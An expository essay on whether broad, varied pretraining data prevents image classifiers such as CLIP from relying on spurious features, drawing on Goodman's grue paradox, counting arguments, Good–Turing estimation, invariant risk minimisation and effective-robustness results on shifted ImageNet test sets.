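# Does broad pretraining data stop models from learning spurious features?

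## Spurious features, grue and the appeal to varied data

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the correct answer in a model's training data but may not predict it elsewhere. In the usual example, a program learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs of cows, all standing on grass, and 1,000 of camels, all standing on sand. It could learn the rule "if the animal is cow-shaped, answer cow" or the rule "if the background is green, answer cow". Both rules classify all 2,000 photographs correctly, so a training procedure that measures only error scores them equally. But they give different answers for a cow on a beach, because its shape matches the cow photographs and its background matches the camel photographs.

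Underdetermination occurs when the training data fits two or more rules that disagree on new cases. Since 2021, models trained on very large and varied web data have performed much better under unfamiliar conditions than earlier models, and several studies attribute this to the data rather than the models' design. It is less clear whether such data eliminates the wrong rules or only confines them to conditions it still does not cover.

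*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024; journal version Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), formally defines spurious correlation. Each training example has an input x, a label y and a further attribute a, such as the background, which does not itself make the example a member of its class. A spurious correlation, written ⟨y, a⟩, is an association between label and attribute in the training set. It does harm when the same attribute also occurs with a different label, because a model that predicts the label from the attribute then answers wrongly. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. The survey also cites pneumonia-detection models that relied on metal tokens visible in the X-rays of particular hospitals.

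Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If we add ten photographs of cows on sand to the 2,000 above, the background rule still gets 2,000 of 2,010 right, or 99.5%, but it gets all ten cows on sand wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst.

### Goodman's emeralds

Philosophers knew of this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a fixed time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t has been green, so every one of them has also been grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.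 An emerald examined before t can stay green for ever and still be grue, although shorter glosses of the word ("green before t and blue afterwards") wrongly suggest that it has to change colour.

The cow and emerald examples each involve two rules that fit the same data but disagree beyond it. They differ in what evidence could decide between the rules. A photograph of a cow on a beach would test the green-background rule. Such cows exist, but whoever collected the photographs missed them. Grue differs from green only for objects that nobody has observed before t, so no evidence gathered before t can count against it, however many emeralds people examine and however many mines they come from. Waiting for t to pass does not solve the problem, since one can define a new predicate with a later t.

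Some rules in machine learning fall between ordinary spurious features and grue. For a model trained only on photographs, the rule "go by shape in photographs and by background in drawings" is grue-like because it agrees with the intended rule on every training example and differs only under a condition missing from the training data. Adding drawings would reveal the difference, but a finite data set always leaves out some condition, and what counts as a new condition depends on the predicates used to describe the data.

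People readily settle on "green" over "grue", and Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts two explanations. Goodman thought that "green" was entrenched in human habits of classification and "grue" was not, and conceded that this might be a historical accident. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped human perception to respond to properties that were worth tracking. Neither explanation carries over easily to a neural network, which does not share that history, and the similarities a network picks up easily may differ from those a person does. Buckner points to experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, in which image classifiers picked up patterns that people cannot recognise but that still predicted the labels of new, natural images.

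Another answer appeals to simplicity. In *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, Deng and Varzi (2019) describe Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as learning theory's way of preferring green to grue. This seems right for emeralds, if one grants that green is the simpler predicate. But it works badly for cows, because a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of an animal, so a preference for simplicity can push a model towards the background. Jiang and colleagues document a "simplicity bias" in neural networks, which tend to learn the easiest predictive pattern first and sometimes ignore more informative ones.

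### Shifted test sets, and models that only look alike

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people later use it. Much of the evidence about shifts in image recognition concerns ImageNet, a collection whose standard version has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its ordinary test photographs come from the same source as the training ones and therefore share their regularities. To study shifts, researchers have built further test sets that keep some or all of the classes and change the pictures:

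- ImageNet-V2 holds new photographs, which its makers gathered by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and graphics, of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-A holds unaltered photographs that its makers selected because an ImageNet-trained classifier got them wrong.
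- ObjectNet holds photographs that crowd workers took of everyday objects in varied settings, positions and viewpoints; 113 of its classes also occur in ImageNet.

Comparisons on these sets often use effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on a shifted test set than baseline models with the same accuracy on the standard test set.

Many current models learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large, general collection of data. In fine-tuning, it continues training on a smaller, narrower set, such as a few thousand labelled medical scans. An alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation is to leave the pretrained model unchanged and fit a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to the vectors the model produces.

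*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test set, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, any two copies gave different answers for about half of the pictures (50.9%), compared with 24.5% on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The paper uses the term "underspecification" for cases where a training procedure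 could return many models with equally good ordinary scores, and those scores can't be used to identify the one that generalises as intended.

They also ran the test on a model with broader pretraining, Big Transfer, which was pretrained on Google's JFT-300M collection of labelled images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet 30 times from the same starting point. It did far better on ObjectNet, with 52.0% accuracy against 25.9% for ResNet-50, and its copies disagreed on only 25.3% of the pictures. Big Transfer was also a larger network, so the improvement cannot be credited to the data alone. But the copies' accuracies still varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test. Broad pretraining had raised performance, but which rules the model learned still depended partly on chance. Since all 30 copies shared their pretraining, the remaining variation must have come from fine-tuning.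 In a parallel study of the language model BERT, however, changing only the pretraining seed could also alter how far the finished model relied on gender stereotypes.

### CLIP and the web collections

Those image models learned from fixed lists of labels. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learns from captions instead, and most of the later debate about varied data concerns models of this kind. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of N images with their N captions and proceeds as follows. The encoders compute a vector uᵢ for each image and a vector vⱼ for each caption, all scaled to length one. The similarity of image i and caption j is then

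sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ / τ,

where τ is a number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. For each image the loss is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

which is small when the image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1. The procedure computes the same loss for each caption over all the images, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the result.

A model trained in this way can label pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort photographs into cows and camels, one passes the phrases "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" through the text encoder and gives each photograph the class whose phrase has the closest embedding. A CLIP model tested zero-shot on ImageNet has not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's training photographs, so it has not learned regularities peculiar to that collection in that way, though it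 may have learned others from the web.

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs and did not release them. The non-profit LAION has since published open datasets of links to web images with their accompanying text, including LAION-400M and the much larger LAION-5B. These are meant to let outside researchers train comparable models and search the data for particular kinds of image.

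### The case for varied data

The hopeful argument is that the green-background rule survives training on the 2,000 photographs because nothing in them contradicts it, whereas a broad web collection would. Hundreds of millions of web pictures include cows on beaches, in barns, in snow and on milk cartons, as well as lawns and football pitches without cows. The background rule gives a wrong answer on each of these, which adds to the loss, so training moves the model away from it. On this view, nobody has to know in advance which features are spurious, because the web is varied enough to break most accidental associations somewhere.

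This is a serious argument, and D'Amour and colleagues make it more exact. They separate two ways a model can come to depend on a spurious feature. Sometimes the training data lack the combinations that would tell the rules apart, and varied data can supply them. In other cases the spurious feature carries information that the rest of the input does not. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model for such data will use them, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

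A model may rely on a spurious feature even when its training data include examples that contradict it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated 1,000 training examples with one intended feature, one spurious feature and a variable number of irrelevant ones. The intended feature predicted the label almost perfectly. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, so about 100 examples contradicted it, but it varied on a scale five times as large. When there were enough irrelevant features, an ordinary linear classifier relied on the spurious feature and in effect memorised the exceptions using the irrelevant ones. Putting all directions in the data on an equal scale ("whitening") largely fixed this without adding examples. A linear model on artificial data is very different from a web-trained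 image encoder, but the result is enough to show that counterexamples in the data don't guarantee that a model will stop using a spurious feature.

So broad pretraining might do any of three things to a wrong rule, and a good score on a shifted test set is not enough to tell which has happened.

A model may stop using the rule because its training examples contradict it. For example, a model may recognise sketches because its training data included many captioned sketches. If so, removing the sketches from the data should bring the errors back.

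Broad training may instead bias the model towards the intended rule even when the examples fit a spurious rule equally well. This is a much stronger claim, because such a bias would resemble the human inclination to generalise with "green" rather than "grue". Supporting it requires a case where no training example distinguishes the two rules and the model still behaves as intended.

The wrong rule may still survive under conditions that the data do not cover. A web-trained model could label cows correctly on grass, sand and snow but rely on the background in a setting that people rarely photograph. Low accuracy in that setting would not be enough to show this, because the pictures might just be hard to recognise. The model would have to mistake the cows for whatever animal usually appears against that background. It might not rely on the background anywhere else, and it would then look robust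 on every test set whose conditions the web data include.

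## What theory says more varied data can rule out

Suppose a collector adds 50 cows on sand to the 1,000 cows on grass and 1,000 camels on sand. The shape rule still classifies every photograph correctly, while the background rule gets 50 of 2,050 wrong, or 2.4%. If these were the only two candidates, any procedure that minimises training error would select the shape rule. But a model could also make no errors by memorising the 50 exceptions and classifying every other photograph by background. It would then label any new cow on sand a camel. Large networks can memorise such exceptions, and the linear classifiers that Holstege and colleagues trained on simulated data did roughly this.

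The new photographs therefore rule out the plain background rule but not a patched version of it. Whether a model learns the patched rule or learns to use shape depends on how the training procedure ranks rules that fit the data equally well.

### Counting the rules that survive

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose we describe every picture by ten yes/no conditions, such as whether the animal is cow-shaped, whether the background is green, and whether the picture is a photograph rather than a drawing. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a rule assigns "cow" or "camel" to each. If the training data cover 1,000 of them, a rule can give either label to each of the other 24 without making a training error. So 2²⁴ rules, about 16.8 million, agree with all the training data.

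*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general result. With n possible inputs, k labels and m inputs observed, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and equal numbers of them give each label at any unobserved input. In the example, about 8.4 million surviving rules label a given uncovered combination "cow" and as many label it "camel". Covering another combination halves the number of surviving rules, but they remain evenly split on every combination still uncovered. With 1,023 combinations covered, two rules remain, and they give the last combination different labels.

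A dataset also cannot cover every combination of conditions just by being large. Twenty-nine yes/no conditions allow about 537 million combinations, more than the 400 million image–caption pairs used to train the original CLIP.

A model's chance of being right on an uncovered combination need not be even, because every useful learner favors some of the surviving rules over others. In a small example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these values. Most people would guess f(x) = x and so expect f(0) = 0, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. A statistician who began by giving every function the same probability would still think all 19 values of f(0) equally likely.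 To do better than chance on new inputs, a learner must start by giving some functions more weight than others, which is called an inductive bias.

Unequal weights can make the 16.8 million rules almost irrelevant. Suppose a learner halves a rule's weight for every extra bit in its description, and each exception adds ten bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 combinations. A rule that differs from the intended one only at a single uncovered combination then has 1/1,024 of the intended rule's weight. All the rivals together, including those with many exceptions, have (1 + 1/1,024)²⁴ − 1, or about 2.4%, of the intended rule's weight. On the original 2,000 photographs, the same preference for short descriptions can favor the background rule over the shape rule, if the background rule takes fewer bits to describe.

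Ebtekar and colleagues also apply their count to the idea that broad pretraining could itself supply good weights. However many problems a learner has solved, the solutions to the rest could still be anything, so past experience helps only a learner that already expects new problems to resemble old ones. Broad training may still make models favour intended rules where the data leave the choice open, but an argument for this has to include some fact about networks and how they train. That is one reason to run experiments that vary the diversity of training tasks.

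Ebtekar and colleagues propose basing the preference on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program and gives short ones more weight. In their version, programs can also use all existing information. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. The method cannot be computed, and they call the evidence that current AI systems resemble it preliminary. Even a system that resembled it perfectly could still give the wrong answer for a particular combination that the data did not cover.

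### When use resembles training

The surviving rules do little damage if the model meets uncovered combinations only rarely. A method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime codebreaking estimates how rarely. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, sets out the problem as follows. Draw n items independently from one source and sort them into types. The "missing mass" is the total probability of all the types that the sample does not contain, or in other words the chance that the next draw is of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

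(number of types seen exactly once) / n.

This works because, if we remove one item from the sample, its type is missing from the rest exactly when the sample contained that type only once. The share of such items therefore estimates how often a new draw would be of an unseen type. If 120 types occur exactly once in 10,000 draws, the estimate is 1.2%. Even a model that was wrong on every unseen type would then lose only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy to them.

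This figure is an estimate, and the true share may be somewhat higher. For n draws, the estimate is on average too high by at most 1/n, whatever the source, according to a result restated in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Random error matters more than this bias. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which for 10,000 draws means a typical error of up to about 0.8 percentage points. A cautious user might therefore plan for 3%. When the missing mass is extremely small, the estimate can also be wrong by a large factor, and no estimator avoids this without assumptions about the source, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

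The estimate also applies only to the source that produced the sample. The original 2,000 photographs contain two types, 1,000 of cows on grass and 1,000 of camels on sand. No type occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. That may be right for a collector who never visits beaches, but it can't be used to predict how often a model will make mistakes on a beach.

Under a distribution shift, no such limit holds in general. In the earlier example, a new source might contain only the 24 uncovered combinations, so every picture would be of an unseen type. A limit does hold if the shift is mild. For example, if no type is more than ten times as common in the new source as in the old, a missing mass of 1.2% can grow to at most 12%. But it is hard to know what factor to use for a change from photographs to sketches, or from one country's hospitals to another's. The 1.2% is also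 an average over all pictures, so it could include every picture of some small group, and worst-group accuracy might then be zero.

### Variety depends on the vocabulary

All of these calculations take the list of types as given. If two pictures must match in every pixel to be of the same type, each of 10,000 different pictures is the only one of its type, and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If they only need to show the same species, the estimate may be close to zero. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to continuous data by counting the points that lie further than a distance r from every other point, but someone still has to choose r and how to measure distance.

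So a sample can be varied when described in one set of terms and uniform when described in another. Photographs of fifty breeds of cow in thirty countries differ in breed and country, but they are all photographs. Emeralds from a hundred mines are all "examined before t". Suppose we add an eleventh condition to the ten above: whether the picture was made after the training data were collected. There are now 2,048 combinations. The same pictures still cover 1,000 of them, but 2¹⁰⁴⁸ rules are now consistent with the data. Collecting more pictures before that date could not have covered the 1,024 combinations that require a later picture.

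As Buckner recounts, Goodman argued that calling "examined before t" an artificial condition does not rule out "grue", because which predicates need that condition depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Bleen" applies to things examined before t that are blue and to all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the predicate with an odd reference to a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so only the history of their use, which Goodman called entrenchment, distinguishes them.

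A model trained on captions must predict the words people use to caption pictures, such as "cow" and "grass", but the captions don't determine which visual patterns it uses to predict them.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves a similar result about simplicity, measured by the length of a hypothesis's shortest description in a universal language, meaning one that can describe anything a computer can generate. Given a finite set of hypotheses that all fit a finite set of observations, any one of them has the shortest description in some universal language. No language is simpler than the others in an absolute sense. Switching between two given languages changes description lengths by no more than a fixed amount, so enough further evidence can outweigh the choice of language, but only if it includes cases on which the hypotheses disagree. For example, more cow photographs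 cannot separate two rules that differ only on drawings, whichever language is used.

On a Bayesian account, varied evidence is still valuable because evidence helps to the extent that the hypotheses a learner takes seriously give it different probabilities. Suppose a learner gives the background rule a probability of 70%, the shape rule 20%, and the mixed rule "shape in photographs, background in drawings" 10%, and expects 1% of labels to be wrong. Another thousand cows on grass change nothing, because all three rules predict their labels equally well. One photograph of a cow on sand with the label "cow" cuts the background rule to about 2% and raises the shape rule to 65% and the mixed rule to 33%. Further photographs leave the shape rule exactly twice as probable as the mixed rule, but a labelled drawing of a cow on sand would help distinguish them.

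The account defines "varied" precisely, but the definition still depends on vocabulary. Whether a set of pictures is usefully varied depends on which rules the learner considers and the probability it initially gives each one. A learner that initially gives grue-like rules almost no probability can ignore them, but this is again an inductive bias that did not come from the pictures.

Neural networks add a further difficulty, because they may use features that people have no words for. Buckner's argument starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that such errors come from more than noise in the training set. Even networks trained only on adversarial images did well on natural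 ones, and removing the features responsible made networks harder to fool but less accurate. Someone collecting data can deliberately vary breed, weather and country, but can hardly do the same for a pattern that nobody can see. A huge web collection may vary such a pattern by accident, but checking the collection against a list of named conditions would not show whether it had.

Buckner allows that some such features may be real, like the differences in plumage that people miss but some birds can see because they have an extra type of colour receptor. Others are more like lens flare, which helps predict where the light in a scene was but owes much of its appearance to the lens. He calls these artifacts and suggests checking whether quite different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes the thing one wants to predict. Grass colour fails the second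 check, for instance, because painting the grass yellow does not turn a cow into a camel. That check is the more useful one here because it can expose a spurious feature even in data where the feature predicts perfectly.

### How many environments are enough

The counting argument allows any rule at all, however contrived. Stronger results need assumptions about how the data arise and which rules the learner considers. One influential proposal is invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced. It uses data from several labelled "environments", such as photographs from different regions, in which the background goes with the animal to different degrees. IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one and the same classifier β is the best possible in every environment:

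minimise the average of Rᵉ(Φ, β) over environments e, subject to β minimising Rᵉ(Φ, ·) for every e,

where Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e. Shape should pass this test because it relates to the label in the same way everywhere. Background should fail, since the best weight to put on it differs between regions.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments this takes. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d others, which are spurious in the sense used here, have a relation that changes with the environment. Every feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. If the observed input is a linear function of the features and the learner is also linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more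 than d environments. With d or fewer, its best solution relies on spurious features.

With ten spurious features, a learner can form a weighted mixture of them by choosing ten weights. Each training environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy for the mixture to have the same best classifier in every environment. Up to ten such equations generally have a solution, and the resulting mixture looks invariant even though it consists entirely of spurious features. The mixture also adds information about the label in the training environments, so using it lowers the loss. An eleventh environment generally rules out any such mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, a predictor that uses only spurious features can even have a lower error in training environments than the best predictor that avoids them.

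Eleven environments are far fewer than 1,024 combinations. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since these features are continuous, but much of the reduction comes from linearity. A linear rule cannot make an exception for one combination, so fitting it to some combinations constrains its predictions for all of them.

Having enough environments does not help if the training objective uses them poorly. In a simple model with two binary features, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors, but a practical version of IRM can still select a predictor that is not invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem required the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation, though two were often enough in their experiments.

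The guarantee does not hold without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside a ball around each training environment, and all the features, as ordinary training would, everywhere else. The balls lie in the space of spurious features, and each is large enough to contain nearly all of its environment's data. On the training data, this predictor is therefore almost indistinguishable from one that uses only the invariant features. With 100 spurious features and one natural choice of radius, their formula bounds the share of training inputs on which the two can differ at e^(−100/8), or about four in a million. In an environment sufficiently far from all the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly every input. If the spurious features' relationship to the label is strongly reversed there,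 and the training environments were similar enough to one another, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

This is a grue-like rule in mathematical form. The theorem proves that the rule exists and very nearly satisfies a commonly used version of the IRM objective. This rules out any guarantee for non-linear models that rests on the training objective alone. The theorem does not show that training a real network would find the rule, and the network's inductive bias might well lead it to a different one. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover the whole space of conditions, IRM would no longer be needed, because ordinary training could be expected to do as well.

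### Rich captions and strong backgrounds

Ordinary training and IRM, as described so far, don't use captions. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the CLIP objective can favour the intended feature when captions are detailed. Their first model describes each picture with two numbers, s for the animal's shape and b for its background. The shape number averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation σ. The background number also averages +1 or −1, but varies very little around those values. The animal appears on its usual background in a share p of the training pictures, where p is close to 1, and in half of the test pictures. The encoders are linear, the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's, and each caption describes everything in its image.

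In these conditions, Xue and colleagues prove, a classifier trained only on class labels gets at most two thirds of the test pictures right, and at most a third of those with the unusual background. It leans on the background because the background is so steady. The CLIP-style model instead answers "cow" when

(1 + σ²)s + (2p − 1)b

is positive. Variation in shape raises the weight on shape. To match a picture with its own caption and not with the caption of some other cow, the model has to attend to what distinguishes one cow from another, and grass that always looks the same is no help with that.

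With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the expression is roughly 2s + b. For a cow on sand, it averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so it is positive, and the model is right, about 69% of the time. For a cow on grass, the average is 3 and the model is right about 93% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore about 81%, compared with at most about 84% using shape alone. More varied backgrounds in the training data reduce the weight on b. If only three quarters of the training pictures had the usual background, the weight would halve and accuracy on cows on sand would rise to about 77%. If half did, the weight would be zero.

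The gain depends on what the captions mention. If they never describe how individual animals differ, accuracy on images of cows on sand falls to 50%, the level of chance. Describing variations in the background makes almost no difference.

In Xue and colleagues' second model, no picture of a class contradicts the spurious rule. Every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some pictures labelled "wolf" have bare trees in the background. A classifier trained on labels gains little from learning about those trees, since they do not help it recognise wolves. If the captions mention them, a CLIP-style model can learn that trees and greenness vary independently, and then recognise a bare tree as a tree. This is partly an example of the second possibility from the previous section, that a model generalises as intended without counterexamples, although here the counterexamples do exist under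 other labels.

The conditions under which varied data rules out a spurious feature are demanding. If the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the intended one, and features appear in other classes at a third of their usual strength, Xue and colleagues' condition for perfect accuracy requires more than 3,500 classes, even with complete captions. With 20,000 classes, captions need to mention each incidental feature about 18% of the time, and below that threshold accuracy is at most 50%. Web data may well contain that many classes, but it is less clear that ordinary captions mention incidental features, such as bare trees behind wolves, that often.

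Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They present a new test set of animal photographs and prove a theorem about nearly the same model, with linear encoders, the same simplified loss and a background that almost always matches the object in training. They conclude that CLIP learns to align backgrounds with object names, and that its objective offers no additional robustness.

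The two theorems assume different background strengths. Xue and colleagues give shape and background the same average size, 1. Wang and colleagues assume that the background takes up a large part of the image and give it an average size of at least (σ² + 2)/2, which is 1.5 when σ = 1. At 1.5, their formula gives an error of at least 50% on cows on sand. At 2, the error is at least 69%. At 1, the same formula gives an error of 31%, which matches Xue and colleagues' accuracy of 69%. The theorems are compatible, and together they show that variation in shape can outweigh a background of equal strength but not a much stronger one.

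Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with ordinary supervised training in an experiment, not in their theorem. The experiment used artificial pictures of nine classes of object, with 80% of each class shown on one particular background colour. They fine-tuned CLIP models with the CLIP objective, using captions that named either the object or the object and its background colour, and found no real advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the colours changed. But neither caption describes how one object differs from another of its class, so Xue and colleagues' theory would predict little benefit here too. A further test with an idealised text encoder also found no real advantage, which is some evidence against the idea that better language understanding would be enough.

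Xue and colleagues' experiments on real captioned photographs only partly support their theory. Replacing the captions with class labels alone reduced robustness, as predicted. CLIP-style training was also more robust than supervised training for a given standard accuracy, but its standard accuracy was lower, so the two had similar accuracy on the shifted test sets. For most of these comparisons, they trained only a small network on top of frozen encoders, which is very different from full-scale training on web data.

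Neither theorem determines how strong backgrounds are relative to objects in web pictures, and the answer probably differs from class to class. *From What to How* (2025) examined the internal components of trained CLIP models and found them more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. It also found over 220 failure cases, including spurious visual correlations and confusions over ambiguous words and text inside images. These results are roughly what one would expect if the intended features were stronger than the background for many classes and weaker for others.

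## How released image-text models compare on shifted test sets

One way to find out whether broad pretraining helps is to compare released models' scores on shifted test sets. But models that do better on ImageNet nearly always do better on the shifted sets too, so a higher score on ObjectNet, for example, may only mean that a model is a better classifier in general.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in which model A scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, they would call A more robust because its accuracy drops by only 5 points, compared with 14 for B. The size of the drop is also not enough to compare models, because it usually shrinks as models improve. An ordinary model with 76%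 accuracy on ImageNet loses about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while the trend for ordinary models implies a loss of only 8.6 points at 88%.

Effective robustness allows for this by comparing a model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, without any technique meant to make them robust. They converted the accuracies to logits and fitted a straight line:

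logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 99% is slightly larger on this scale than a rise from 50% to 90%. When a shifted set has fewer classes than ImageNet, acc₁ is the accuracy on ImageNet photographs from the shifted set's classes only.

For ImageNet-V2, w is about 0.91 and b is about −0.48, inferred from published scores. An ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore get about 69% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 90% should get about 82%. If the shifted set in the example were ImageNet-V2, A's effective robustness would be about +6 points and B's about −6.

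### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. The line accounted for almost all the variation among standard models on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Of the 204 models, 86 used an explicit robustness technique, such as training on distorted pictures. These techniques often helped against the artificial distortions they were designed for, but gave little or no effective robustness on new photographs.

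Training on much more data was the main exception, and its benefits were small and uneven. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, one pretrained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above it, and one trained on the 300 million images of JFT-300M was 0.2 points below it. Quantity alone does not seem to explain the gains, because when Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line.

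The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, at up to 29.1 points for models with extra data, though Taori and colleagues warn that this data may have included renditions. A large score on this measure does not require varied data, since one model trained only on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. Its training used pictures altered to make it misclassify them, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R was still 5.7 points higher than that of the same kind of network without this training.

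In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of task, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. For ImageNet-V2, they found an r² of 0.996 across 219 models. When the task was to sort small pictures into ten classes, changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples only moved it along the line. Much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, followed the same line.

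A model's accuracy on familiar data does not always predict its accuracy on shifted data. For microscope images of breast tissue, models that scored about 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on those from a new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the two accuracies more closely related.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A distribution shift changes the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and also displaces their centres along a random direction. In such a space, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so the random displacement hardly affects a linear classifier that does not depend on it. The other changes affect all such classifiers in the same way:

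probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(standard accuracy),

where the probit is a rescaling much like the logit. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, for example, a classifier with 90% on the standard set gets about 82% on the shifted one.

This result requires the classifier to have no information about the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain such information, which could put a model above the line. For example, drawings from the web would give a model some information about the shift from photographs to sketches. Because the direction is assumed to be random, the result also doesn't cover shifts that target a feature the models use, such as moving every cow to a beach. So even if models fall close to a line on ImageNet-V2, that is weak evidence that they don't rely on backgrounds.

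Their own tests of pretraining gave mixed results. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images were more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, similar networks followed a different line. They suggest the results may differ because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. That variety may help with photographs from a newly placed wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

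### A ResNet-101 and a CLIP model with equal scores

In the 2021 post that introduced CLIP, OpenAI compared a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The CLIP model, tested zero-shot, matched the ResNet-101's score of 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNet-101 fell to 64.3% and the CLIP model to 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and the CLIP model scored 88.9%.

Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, the difference between their ImageNet-V2 scores, 5.8 points, is already close to CLIP's effective robustness. To calculate it properly we need the line. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-101 with 76.2% on ImageNet that is 0.08 points above the line for ImageNet-V2. If this is the network OpenAI used, as the matching accuracy suggests, then β(76.2%) is about 64.2%, and

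ρ(CLIP) = 70.1 − 64.2 = 5.9 points.

That is nearly three times the best result in Taori and colleagues' list, 2.1 points.

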